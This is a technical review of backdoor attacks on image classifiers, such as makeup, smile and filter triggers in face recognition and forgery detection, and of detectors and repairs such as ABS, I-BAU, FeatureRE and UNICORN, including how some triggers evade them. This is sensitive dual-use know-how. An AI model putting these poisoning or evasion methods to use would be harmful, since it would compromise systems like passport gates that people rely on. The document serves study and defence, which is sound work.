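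Makeup transfer is a form of style transfer that copies the lipstick, eye shadow and skin tone of one face onto another. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator to do this. One term in the generator's loss compares each result with a rough version made by histogram matching, which adjusts the colours of the lips, skin and eye area to match their distribution in the reference face.

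The attacker uses 16 reference faces with different makeup. Each training photograph gets the makeup of the reference face most similar to it, so the network's internal representations of the poisoned images vary more, which makes the images harder to find as a group. At test time, the attacker uses only the reference face chosen most often in training.

Sun and colleagues attacked three networks on 62 people from the PubFig dataset and 270 from VGGFace2, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives the averages. In the simple version, the attacker prepares the data once and doesn't change it during training.

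| Dataset | Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | No backdoor | 89.0% | – |
| PubFig | Simple | 85.1% | 95.4% |
| PubFig | Full | 89.4% | 96.0% |
| VGGFace2 | No backdoor | 98.7% | – |
| VGGFace2 | Simple | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| VGGFace2 | Full | 98.4% | 99.8% |

Sun and colleagues say that the attacker only needs to poison data and send queries to the model. This is true of the simple version, which doesn't need the queries. In the full version, the attacker obtains the model after 150 of 300 passes over the data, uses its internal features to adjust the generator, and replaces the poisoned images before training continues. Few outsiders could do this. On PubFig, the extra access hardly changed the success rate, but it prevented a loss of about 4 percentage points in clean accuracy.

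A developer could also easily spot the attack by counting the photographs per person in the training set. With 270 people, each person has about 0.37% of the photographs. If 10% of all photographs receive the target person's label, that person has about 27 mislabelled photographs for every genuine one.

STRIP and spectral signatures did not separate the poisoned images from clean ones. Neural Cleanse needed a mask of more than 160 to force the target label, compared with less than 40 for a BadNets patch. However, Sun and colleagues ran the search only for the target label, and the anomaly index cannot be computed without results for the other labels.

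### Smiling fakes

A face-forgery detector has only two labels, "real" and "fake", and an attacker wants it to accept fakes as real. Han and colleagues generated faces with a trigger and added them to the training data with the label "real". They also added the same faces without the trigger, correctly labelled "fake". Without the correctly labelled faces, the detector tended to accept all of the attacker's generated faces.

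Two triggers used facial attributes: a broad smile alone, and a broad smile on a younger face. A third, which gave the faces rough skin, came from an optimiser that searched the latent space for a change that would fool a substitute detector. The poisoning rate was 2.78%.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.99% | – |
| Rough skin | 99.99% | 97.1% |
| Broad smile | 99.91% | 97.7% |
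| Broad smile and younger face | 99.84% | 99.3% |
| WaNet | 99.89% | 98.4% |
| BadNets patch | 99.98% | 99.8% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack succeeds more than 99% of the time and lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, with a poisoning rate below 3%. Only the combination of smile and age meets all three thresholds in this comparison. With faces from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, both attribute triggers succeeded about 96.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 3.99%.

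Han and colleagues also asked 22 people which images looked poisoned. The participants picked 9% of the younger smiling faces, 7% of the warped faces and 2% of the clean ones. These percentages are consistent with 44 answers per attack, so the first two would differ by only one answer.

Rotating each test image by 10° cut the success rate of the BadNets patch to 11.0% and that of WaNet to 62.7%, but the two attribute triggers stayed above 98%. Triggered and clean faces had similar entropies under STRIP. Heatmaps highlighted the mouth, which did not reveal the backdoor. Neural Cleanse's usual test doesn't work here because it can't identify an outlier among only two labels.

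### What each attacker needs

The four papers assume different kinds of access, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

| Trigger | Access to training | Labels of triggered training images | How the attacker activates the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceApp filters | Trains the model for the victim | Wrong | Edits a digital photograph |
| Facial movements | Retrains an existing model for the victim | Wrong | Smiles or moves part of the face |
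| Hairstyle (BAAT) | Edits some training images | Correct | Edits a digital photograph |
| Makeup (full version) | Poisons data, obtains the half-trained model and replaces the data | Wrong | Edits a digital photograph |
| Smiling fakes | Adds generated images | Wrong | Generates a new face |

BAAT's attacker has the least power, which partly explains its lower success rates. Sarkar and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training, but they plant the backdoor with the standard BadNets method, so an attacker who can only poison the training data could probably do the same.

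The wrong labels are easier to notice in a face recognition dataset than in the forgery dataset. Anyone who knows the people in a recognition dataset can spot a photograph with the wrong name. But a good generated face looks real, so a person checking the forgery dataset would find nothing odd about the label "real".

The facial movements are the only triggers that don't require software at test time. Real purple hair or makeup might activate the other backdoors, but the experiments tested those only with edited images.

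### Clean-image backdoors

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without editing any training images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers a company that collects its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them. The firm chooses a feature that some of the photographs already have, such as a cloudy sky, and gives those photographs the target label. The network then learns to associate the feature with that label.

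The experiments used a much simpler feature than clouds. For CIFAR-10, the attacker calculates a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom-right 3-by-3 square of each image and relabels the 5% of images with the highest sums. At test time, some images already have a high enough sum, and the attacker can raise the sums of the others by adding a faint pattern to the corner.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 assigned the target label to 89.9% of images that naturally had the feature, but to only 48.2% of altered images. For a small vision transformer, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%.

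As with the photographs of cars with racing stripes, the distinction between additive and non-additive triggers doesn't apply to the unedited training images. At test time, the attacker adds the same corner pattern to each image, but scales it according to how far that image's sum is from the threshold. This is a mixed case, like the noise that a network generates for each image. If an image already has the feature, the attacker adds nothing. The distinction therefore describes how an attacker makes triggered images, and images made in different ways can activate the same backdoor. For example, a FaceApp smile, a generated smile or a real one might all activate a backdoor that responds to smiles.

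The facial movements that Sarkar and colleagues tested as triggers in 2020 already fit this description, since the CelebA photographs were unedited and only their labels were wrong. The paper nevertheless claims to be the first to carry out such an attack on ordinary image classification.

An inspector can detect a clean-image backdoor from the training labels but not from the pixels, because every photograph is genuine. A classifier trained on a small trusted set, like the one Turner and colleagues used, might find many of the mislabelled images. However, companies expect some mistakes from outside labellers, and the mislabelled images in this experiment came from all the other classes, so they could pass for ordinary errors. To recognise an attack, the inspector would have to notice what the images have in common. This is feasible if everyone wrongly labelled "Tom" is smiling, but very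 difficult if the common feature is a weighted sum of nine pixels. The paper leaves tests against existing detectors to future work.

### Accidental activation

Like a tilted object, an attribute that occurs naturally can activate a backdoor by accident. Let p be the share of ordinary test faces that have the attribute, s the share of these that the network assigns to the target label, and A its accuracy when the backdoor stays inactive. If we ignore faces that really belong to the target class, then

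clean accuracy = A × (1 − p × s)

If s is close to 1, roughly a share p of ordinary inputs activates the backdoor. With invented values of A = 95% and s = 90%, the clean accuracy is:

- 60.8% if 40% of faces have the attribute
- 90.7% if 5% have it
- 94.9% if 0.1% have it

The attacker therefore needs a rare attribute. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, p was set to 5% and s was 89.9%. One test image in ten already belongs to the target class, so the backdoor should make about 4% of otherwise correct answers wrong. The paper describes the actual loss of accuracy as slight.

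A common attribute is also hard to turn into a trigger. Suppose an attacker makes 5% of the training faces smile and gives them the target label, while 40% of the remaining faces already smile and keep their correct labels. The faces that already smiled make up 38% of the whole set, so only 5 / (5 + 38) = 12% of smiling faces have the target label, and the network is unlikely to learn to associate smiles with it. If only 0.1% of the remaining faces already had the attribute, 98% of the faces with it would have the target label. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an attribute value that rarely appears in the dataset, such as purple hair.

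Sarkar and colleagues avoided this conflict by keeping the trigger expressions out of the clean images, so the network could learn the trigger easily. However, a test on expressionless faces would not reveal that the backdoor would also activate whenever a traveller smiled at a passport gate.

Combining attributes makes accidental activation rarer. If 5% of faces have a very broad smile and 10% look very young, and the two are independent, only 0.5% have both. Han and colleagues use this reasoning to justify their combined trigger. But smiles and age may not be independent, and a network might learn to respond to the smile alone.

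The choice of target label can also hide accidental activation. If a forgery detector's backdoor has the target label "real", a real face that activates it still gets the correct label, so only fake faces can reveal the problem. Half of the test images were fake, so the combined trigger's accuracy loss of 0.15 percentage points could mean that the detector wrongly accepted up to an additional 0.3% of the fakes.

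The full version of MakeupAttack did not lower average clean accuracy on PubFig, even though makeup seems too common to be a good trigger and many of the celebrities in the dataset presumably wear it. The network may have learned some trace of the generator instead of the makeup. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues report that the makeup became less obvious and the attack success rate rose slightly after they adjusted the generator. Such a trace would rarely occur by accident, but an attacker probably couldn't reproduce it with real lipstick.

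Even a rare attribute may expose a backdoor in a busy system. If a gate checks 20,000 passengers a day, 0.1% of them have the attribute, and the attack succeeds on 90% of those, the system will mistake about 18 passengers a day for the same person. Clean accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, but staff would probably notice the same name coming up repeatedly.

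## Detectors that search for transformations

Neural Cleanse and similar tools search for a fixed mask and pattern. No fixed mask and pattern can make every face smile or warp every photograph, so these tools usually miss such triggers. Later defences search for a transformation of the whole image that forces the model to output a particular label, or for the activations that a trigger produces inside the network, and most do both.

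*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between detecting a backdoored model, cleaning it, and detecting poisoned images once the model is in use. ABS, FeatureRE and UNICORN detect backdoored models. I-BAU cleans a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, and Beatrix examines individual images.

### Why a wide search needs limits

Neural Cleanse searches only for masks and patterns. A wider search would be

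minimise over T: ℓ(f(T(x)), t), averaged over clean images x

where t is the label under test and T can be any function that turns one image into another. This search has a useless solution. T could ignore x and always return the same photograph of a truck. Any good classifier labels that photograph "truck", so the loss is close to zero whether or not the model has a backdoor. A less extreme T could paint wheels onto every picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, warn that a direct search tends to find general transformations that aren't specific to the backdoor.

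The defender therefore needs constraints that rule out changes to what the picture shows but still allow the attacker's transformation. These constraints can limit the form of T, how much the pixels change, or which activations change.

### ABS: one neuron at a time

ABS stands for "artificial brain stimulation". The name comes from a medical technique that applies an electric current to brain cells to find out what they do. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, do something similar to a classifier:

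1. Run one clean image per label through the network and record the activations.
2. Vary the activation of one neuron over a wide range, and keep the other neurons in its layer at their recorded values.
3. Record how each label's score changes, and repeat this for every neuron.
4. Keep the ten neurons that most strongly favour a single label.
5. For each of these, search for a trigger that activates it.

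In one illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the score for "car" is 0.1. Raising the activation to 70 raises the score to 1.2, and the network now labels the image "car". A backdoor has to work on any image, so the same jump should appear whichever image the defender starts from, and one image per label is enough.

Step 4 has to separate backdoor neurons from neurons that detect ordinary features. In an invented example, stimulating a neuron raises the "truck" score by 9, 7 and 8 in three images and the "frog" score by 6, 0.5 and 1. ABS takes the smallest rise for each label, 7 and 0.5, and ranks the neuron by the difference between the two largest of these, 6.5. A neuron that raised both "truck" and "car" by 7 would score 0. It probably detects a feature that trucks and cars share, such as wheels.

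The search in step 5 minimises

cost = −w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃|m| − w₄ SSIM(x, T(x))

where f₁ is the activation of the chosen neuron, f₂ is the change in the other neurons of its layer, |m| is the size of the mask, and the four w are weights. If the neuron only detects an ordinary feature, it is hard to activate without also changing its neighbours, so the search should fail.

ABS runs this search for two kinds of trigger. One is the masked patch. The other is a simple change to the whole image:

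T(x) = w₅x + w₆max(x) + w₇min(x) + w₈avg(x)

Here max(x), min(x) and avg(x) are copies of the image in which each pixel has the largest, smallest or average value in its neighbourhood. The search only has to find the weights. With w₅ = 1.1 and the others at 0, T brightens every pixel by a tenth. With w₈ = 1 and the others at 0, it blurs the image. The formula is too simple to draw a truck on an image, which keeps the search from finding useless solutions of that kind. But it can't move part of an image to one side or add brushstrokes either, and Liu and colleagues leave more complex transformations to future work.

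The tests of ABS covered 177 backdoored models, 44 of which had an Instagram filter as the trigger, and 144 clean models. For each combination of dataset and network, the recovered filter forced the target label on at least 90% of the images not used in the search. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in only 17% to 33% of the models with filter triggers, even with the full training set. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the ABS figure measures how well a recovered trigger works, while the Neural Cleanse figures measure how many models it caught.

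ABS compares each recovered trigger's success rate with the rates for 100 randomly chosen neurons and flags the model if the rate is an outlier. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released code instead flags any model in which the rate is above 88%. On CIFAR-10, the highest rate in a clean model was 80%, only 8 percentage points below that threshold.

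### Triggers that ABS misses

ABS assumes that a single neuron can activate the backdoor. This is plausible for a plain filter, because a network can detect an even tint with one channel. A complicated trigger, however, may depend on many neurons together. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that a trigger spread over the image can easily bypass ABS for this reason, and that ABS doesn't cover several triggers with the same target label. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a backdoor that responded only when an image contained both a yellow triangle and a red square, which ABS missed. That trigger was additive, so the assumption can fail for reasons unrelated to how the attacker changes the pixels.

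Liu and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector, ABS, with three training losses meant to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still detected every backdoored model, but it had to test 40 candidate neurons instead of 10. The retraining step in the sunrise attack was more successful, perhaps because it repeatedly found and removed the simple features the network had learned.

Sarkar and colleagues gave three reasons why ABS should miss their facial triggers. First, ABS was tested on triggers covering at most 25% of the image, whereas theirs covered at least 77%. But the 25% limit applies only to the patches in those tests, which also included Instagram filters that changed the whole image. The second reason, that facial triggers are naturally spread out and so likely to involve several neurons, is more convincing. Third, ABS is designed to find triggers that work on images of any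 class, but their photo-filter attacks worked for only one person.

### I-BAU: removing an additive pattern

I-BAU, by Zeng and colleagues, repairs a model by solving two problems together:

min over θ, max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner search looks for a single pattern δ that causes the most errors when added to n clean images. The outer search changes the weights θ so that the model gives the correct labels yᵢ despite the pattern. The defender doesn't need to know the target label. Ordinary adversarial training is similar but calculates a separate δ for each image.

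The simplest method would alternate between finding δ and adjusting θ. Zeng and colleagues found this unstable, partly because the inner search never quite finds the worst pattern. They therefore calculate the gradient for θ in two parts:

total gradient = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ) × ∂H/∂δ

where H is the average loss. The first part treats δ as fixed. The second allows for the fact that the best δ changes when the weights change.

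To see why this helps, suppose that θ and δ are single numbers and H = θδ − δ²/2. The worst δ then equals θ, so for θ = 10 it is 10, and the correct gradient for θ is also 10. If the inner search stops early at δ = 8, the first part gives only 8. In the second part, dδ/dθ is 1 and ∂H/∂δ is θ − δ = 2, which adds the missing 2. A real network has too many weights to calculate the second part exactly, so I-BAU approximates it.

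On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the success rates of seven additive triggers from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The defender had 5,000 clean images, and one round of the outer search was often enough.

Zeng and colleagues also tested four attacks that they call non-additive, again on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
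|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image replacement | 83.8% | 82.1% | 100% | 0% |
| WaNet | 94.4% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| Input-aware attack | 87.3% | 86.5% | 99.2% | 9.6% |
| Hidden trigger, 20 rounds | 73.4% | 84.6% | 89.0% | 11.1% |
| Hidden trigger, 90 rounds | 73.4% | 84.1% | 89.0% | 0.2% |

They regard a success rate of about 10% as chance level on this ten-class dataset.

Only WaNet is clearly non-additive. In the replacement attack, a Hello Kitty picture replaces the whole image, which is equivalent to applying an opaque patch with a mask of all ones. Every triggered test image is identical, so the success rate can only be 0% or 100%. The hidden-trigger attack alters each training image with noise calculated for that image, but the attacker pastes a patch onto the test images. This attack started from a damaged model. It succeeded only 18.3% of the time with the original settings,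 so Zeng and colleagues allowed much stronger noise. The input-aware attack is a mixed case because a network generates a new pattern for each image.

### Why an additive search might help against a warp

I-BAU never searches for a warp, so its success against WaNet needs an explanation. Zeng and colleagues leave the theory to future work.

One possibility is that the network turns many different pixel changes into a similar signal in its later layers that leads to the target label. An added pattern might produce this signal too, even if it looks nothing like a warp. Retraining the model to ignore the pattern would then weaken the link between the signal and the label, so the warp would lose its effect.

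Alternatively, the extra training on clean images might disrupt the backdoor without any help from the pattern. The tests on additive triggers are some evidence against this, because fine-pruning also includes training on clean images and left six of the seven success rates at about 90% or more. But Zeng and colleagues did not retrain the WaNet model on the same clean images without δ. That comparison would have shown how much the pattern contributes.

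The WaNet result comes from one downloaded model, which was repaired with a step size of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for the Hello Kitty attack. The difference may be because the two models used different networks, but a real defender would have to choose the step size without knowing the trigger.

### FeatureRE: a region of feature space

FeatureRE applies the mask to activations instead of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that triggered images give certain neurons nearly the same values, whatever else the images show. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and two triggered images produce the activations (2, 5, 9) and (7, 1, 9). If the model outputs the target label whenever the third value is 9, the triggered images lie on a plane in feature space. With more neurons, this plane becomes a hyperplane.

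To find it, FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into activations, and the second part, B, turns those into a label. The search is

minimise over F and m: ℓ(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ s), t)

where F is a neural network that transforms images, m is a mask over the activations, a = A(x) are the activations of a clean image, and s is the average of A(F(x)) over the clean images. The formula replaces the masked activations of a clean image with those that F typically produces, and checks whether the label changes to t. Three constraints apply:

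- the mean squared difference between F(x) and x is at most τ₁
- the standard deviation of the masked activations across transformed images is at most τ₂
- the mask covers at most a share τ₃ of the activations, normally 5%

The first is meant to prevent F from painting a truck. The second requires F to produce nearly the same masked activations for every image, as a trigger does. The third reflects the assumption that only a few neurons carry the backdoor. FeatureRE tries every label and flags the model if the replacement works on more than 80% of images.

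F can in principle be a warp or a filter, and the defender doesn't have to specify which. Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with ABS and with K-Arm, a method that searches for a fixed pixel pattern. For each trigger, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and gave the defender ten clean images per class. The table shows how many of the 20 backdoored models each method found.

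| Trigger | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Filter | 0 | 13 | 18 |
| WaNet | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Input-aware attack | 2 | 3 | 19 |

FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models in each test, while the other two methods flagged none. FeatureRE detected 8 of 10 WaNet models trained on traffic signs, with no false alarms.

ABS detected over half of the WaNet models, even though the formula it uses to search for triggers contains no warp. The formula does cover blurs, and some of these models may have learned to detect the slight blur that interpolation causes when an image is warped.

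FeatureRE can also repair a model by reversing the sign of the activations in the mask. Wang and colleagues compared this with I-BAU, again with ten clean images per class:

| Trigger | Attack success before | After I-BAU | After FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 99.0% | 18.2% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 98.2% | 6.8% | 0.04% |
| Input-aware attack | 92.4% | 10.3% | 0.4% |

I-BAU lowered clean accuracy by about 4 to 5 percentage points, while FeatureRE lowered it by at most 0.2. The test also supports the earlier I-BAU results, because a different team reproduced them on new models with far fewer clean images.

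FeatureRE depends on the trigger's activations working independently of the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker controls training and adds a loss that makes the trigger's activations and those of the image depend on each other. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 87.4% compared with 94.3% for an ordinary BadNets model, and the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 93.7%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might reject the model for its low clean accuracy alone.

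### UNICORN: searching for the right space

UNICORN, from largely the same team, keeps the masked-patch formula but lets the search choose where to apply it:

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. For an ordinary patch, φ leaves the pixels unchanged. No fixed pixel pattern can turn every photograph grey, but if φ converts the image to HSV, the attacker only has to replace every saturation value with 0. This replacement is a kind of patch that covers one of the three channels.

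The defender doesn't know φ, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to stand in for it, P for φ and Q for φ⁻¹. The search is

minimise over P, Q, m, p and m′: ℓ(f(T(x)), t), where T(x) = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ p)

with these constraints:

- ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ < 0.01, so converting an image there and back leaves it almost unchanged
- |m| is less than 10% of the new representation
- SSIM(T(x), x) > 0.85, so the triggered image still resembles the original
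- ℓ(B(m′ ⊙ A(T(x)) + (1 − m′) ⊙ A(x′)), t) < 0.5, where x′ is a different image and m′ is a small mask over the activations

The first two constraints don't exclude the useless solution, because Q could return the original image for an unaltered code and a photograph of a truck whenever the masked part of the code equals p. The third constraint excludes it because a truck doesn't resemble the original frog.

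The fourth is a transplant test. It puts the masked activations from a triggered image into the activations of an unrelated image. If the model still outputs the target label, those activations cause that label regardless of what the picture shows, as a trigger's activations should.

Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, using ten clean images per class. The table compares how often each trigger recovered by UNICORN and Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 forced the target label on new images.

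| Trigger in the model | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Blended | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| 1977 filter | 63.6% | 96.5% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.5% | 94.6% |
| Moon filter | 73.9% | 97.5% |
| WaNet | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 55.8% | 99.3% |

The results varied more across other networks. UNICORN's success rates ranged from 84.5% to 100% for WaNet and from 82.3% to 99.5% for BppAttack. The average over all attacks and networks was 95.6%.

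*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme that funded both UNICORN and FeatureRE, cites this 95.6% average as evidence that UNICORN is a robust defence. But all the models in this test had backdoors, so the average is not a detection rate and doesn't show how often the same search would succeed in a clean model.

The Neural Cleanse column is also relevant to why I-BAU works. A fixed pattern made the WaNet model assign the target label to 62% of images, far above chance. A backdoor planted with a warp may therefore respond partly to an added pattern. This is weak evidence, since a large enough pattern can also force a label in a clean model.

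When Wang and colleagues removed the similarity constraint, the main content of the transformed images became difficult to recognise. When they removed the transplant test, the average success rate of the recovered triggers on one network fell from 94.3% to 64.6%, even though a search with fewer constraints would be expected to force the label more often. Overfitting probably caused the drop. With only 100 clean images, a powerful search can find a transformation that works on those images but fails on new ones, and the transplant test makes such a transformation harder to find.

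### BTI-DBF: identifying the benign features first

BTI-DBF, short for "backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features", starts with the activations that the model needs for its normal work. According to *BAN* (2024), its first step is

minimise over m: ℓ(B(m ⊙ A(x)), y) − ℓ(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y)

where y is the correct label. The model should classify well with the activations inside the mask and badly with those outside it. The second step searches for a transformation T that changes the first group as little as possible and the second as much as possible. In symbols, this amounts to

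minimise over T: ‖m ⊙ (A(T(x)) − A(x))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (A(T(x)) − A(x))‖

This excludes the truck photograph differently from UNICORN. Painting a truck over a frog would greatly change the activations that the model uses to recognise frogs, so the first term would be large. Neither formula contains the target label, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the search for every label.

*BAN* points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask. The optimiser can lower the loss by including more activations until the mask consists entirely of ones. The second group is then empty, and the search for T has no backdoor activations to target. This seems especially likely because clean images hardly activate some backdoor neurons, so including those neurons in the mask barely changes the loss. *BAN* fixes this by replacing the first step with one that penalises large masks.

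### Beatrix: comparing Gram matrices

Beatrix checks images without reconstructing a trigger. It uses Gram matrices, which neural style transfer uses to describe style. Each entry in a Gram matrix is the sum, over all positions, of the products of two channels' activations. The defender calculates these matrices for clean images of each class and flags a new image as suspicious if its matrix differs too much from those of its predicted class.

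The matrix can reveal changes that leave average activations the same. Suppose two channels have the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) at four positions. Both averages are 0.5, and the matrix entry for the pair is 0 because the channels are never active at the same position. If a transformation changes the second channel to (1, 1, 0, 0), its average is still 0.5, but the entry rises to 2.

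This makes Gram matrices a natural choice for finding style triggers, and they might also reveal a warp that changes which features occur together. The method doesn't search through transformations, so a truck photograph isn't a problem for it. But it needs a triggered image, which a buyer checking a model before use doesn't have. Like spectral signatures, the method would probably struggle with a smile that is common in the target class.

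### Transformations outside the limits

Constraints that rule out useless solutions may also rule out real triggers. UNICORN requires an SSIM above 0.85, but the Nashville filter scored 0.72 on average in the visibility study by Liu, Li and colleagues. UNICORN would therefore have to find a weaker version of that filter that still activates the backdoor. This may often be possible, because networks usually respond to a range of similar triggers.

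Rotation is a harder case because SSIM and the mean squared difference compare pixels in fixed positions, which makes them a poor guide to whether the content has changed. A 16° tilt changes nothing important in a photograph of a frog, but both measures would probably show a drastic change because the tilted image no longer lines up with the original.

FeatureRE and BTI-DBF, which constrain activations, both assume that the backdoor uses activations the model can do without. As with fine-pruning, this assumption may not hold when the trigger is a smile, because a face recogniser may need the neurons that the backdoor uses. Wang and colleagues cite the sunrise attack as one that older searches miss, but they tested neither FeatureRE nor UNICORN on a CycleGAN style or an edited face.

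Even if the constraints allow the right transformation, the optimiser still has to find it. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the GRASP study found that the outputs of backdoored models often change slowly around triggered inputs. This helps a search that moves in small steps, because a nearly correct trigger works and the optimiser can improve it. An attacker could try to make the backdoor more exact by also training on images that have nearly correct triggers but keep their correct labels. WaNet's noise mode does this with noisy warps, and BATT does it with smaller rotations. Noise mode didn't protect WaNet from FeatureRE, which detected 18 of the 20 WaNet models trained on CIFAR-10.

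## Results in common benchmarks and false alarms in clean models

Researchers who proposed an attack or a detector reported most of the figures so far, and they also chose the datasets, the poisoning rates and the settings of rival methods. Other researchers have repeated some of these tests, and their results vary with how the victim trains the network. Experiments on clean models raise a different problem, because a detector can find a working trigger in those too.

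### What BackdoorBench covers

Papers that introduce new methods often compare them with only a few older ones. To make comparisons fairer, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides shared code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. It reports 11,492 tests of an attack against a defence, using four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates. This is fewer than a quarter of the 20 × 32 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 51,200 possible combinations.

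The benchmark lists seven of the 20 attacks as non-additive: WaNet, BppAttack, LIRA, ISSBA, CTRL, FTrojan and Poison Ink. Only WaNet and BppAttack are clearly non-additive. LIRA and ISSBA add generated noise. CTRL and FTrojan are also listed as sample-agnostic, but they would be additive if their residual were the same in every image. The input-aware attack, which Zeng and colleagues called non-additive, is listed as additive. An average over the seven attacks would therefore be weak evidence about triggers that transform the image.

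None of the 20 attacks uses a photo filter, an artistic style, a facial attribute or a rotation. Wu and colleagues left out methods that have many settings or rely on third-party algorithms for some steps, because their results are hard to reproduce. That rule would probably exclude the sunrise attack, which needs a CycleGAN and several rounds of retraining.

The benchmark's 32 defences have a similar gap, as they include Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and Beatrix but not ABS, FeatureRE or UNICORN. Most of the 32 repair a model or look for poisoned images, so the benchmark's results aren't enough to judge how well defences that search for transformations work.

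### The warp in a partly frozen network

In an earlier study from 2023, Abad and colleagues tested BadNets, ISSBA and WaNet under conditions harder for an attacker. The victim downloads a network already trained on ImageNet and freezes most of its weights. Only the last layer and some scaling layers learn from the poisoned data, except in AlexNet, an older network, where the last three layers learn. The attacker can only poison data and doesn't know which network the victim will use.

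At a 2% poisoning rate, the BadNets patch succeeded up to 99% of the time, ISSBA's hidden noise up to 90% and WaNet's warp up to 59%. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the noise succeeded at most 50% of the time and the warp at most 12%. These success rates include images of the target class, so on CIFAR-10 a success rate of about 10% means the attack failed.

The comparison favours the patch, which was tested in three sizes, five positions and three colours. Many of those versions did badly. With 1% of the images poisoned, for example, enlarging a black patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised its success rate on one network from 40% to more than 90%.

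Freezing the weights probably hurt the warp more than the patch. A frozen layer can't develop a new filter for the trigger, so the last layer can only use features the network learned from ordinary photographs. Those features may respond much better to a black square than to a half-pixel warp. Even the patch had a success rate of nearly 0% on AlexNet when only the last layer was trained.

Raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% with the same training also had a large effect. No experiment here changed only the frozen layers, so it isn't clear how much of WaNet's weak result they explain. WaNet can work, but an attacker who adds a few images to someone else's dataset shouldn't expect the 99% success rate that Nguyen and Tran reported.

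Abad and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse on the strongest version of each attack on CIFAR-10:

| Network | BadNets patch | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Flagged, correct target | Flagged, several targets | Flagged, target not identified |
| VGG | Missed | Flagged, several targets | Flagged, target not identified |
| GoogLeNet | Flagged, wrong target | Missed | Missed |
| AlexNet | Flagged, correct target | Flagged, several targets | Missed |

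Neural Cleanse flagged two of the four WaNet models, so the warp doesn't reliably evade it. Nguyen and Tran's own models evaded detection only after training with noise mode. But Neural Cleanse never identified WaNet's target label, and Abad and colleagues report its results only for backdoored models. The flags could therefore reflect weaknesses that a clean model would also have.

The backdoored models were easier to repair than the original papers suggest. Retraining for two passes over the data, without removing any neurons, sharply reduced the success rates of WaNet and ISSBA. Nguyen and Tran had reported that removing neurons did not disable WaNet without ruining the classifier.

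### The warp on ImageNet

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figures, from attacks on networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In this test the attacker controls training and no layers are frozen. WaNet succeeded 99.98% of the time on a ResNet50, with a clean accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 76.7% for a network without a backdoor. WaNet's warp can therefore work on large photographs and with many classes.

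The table gives attack success rates before and after five repair methods. SAU retrains the network on images with small pixel changes that mislead it, CLP removes channels that are unusually sensitive to input changes, and OTBR merges the network with a pruned copy of itself. The methods that needed data used 1% of it.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | SAU | CLP | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
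| BadNets patch | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 65.2% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| ReFool (reflection) | 97.7% | 92.3% | 48.5% | 37.1% | 87.2% | 98.4% |
| WaNet (warp) | 99.98% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 90.8% |

The only non-additive trigger in the table was the easiest to remove, and the blended pattern was the hardest. The three repairs that worked best on WaNet lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. After CLP, the WaNet model's accuracy was 77.3%, higher than both its accuracy before the repair and that of the network without a backdoor, so the evaluations may not have been identical and the accuracy figures may not be fully comparable.

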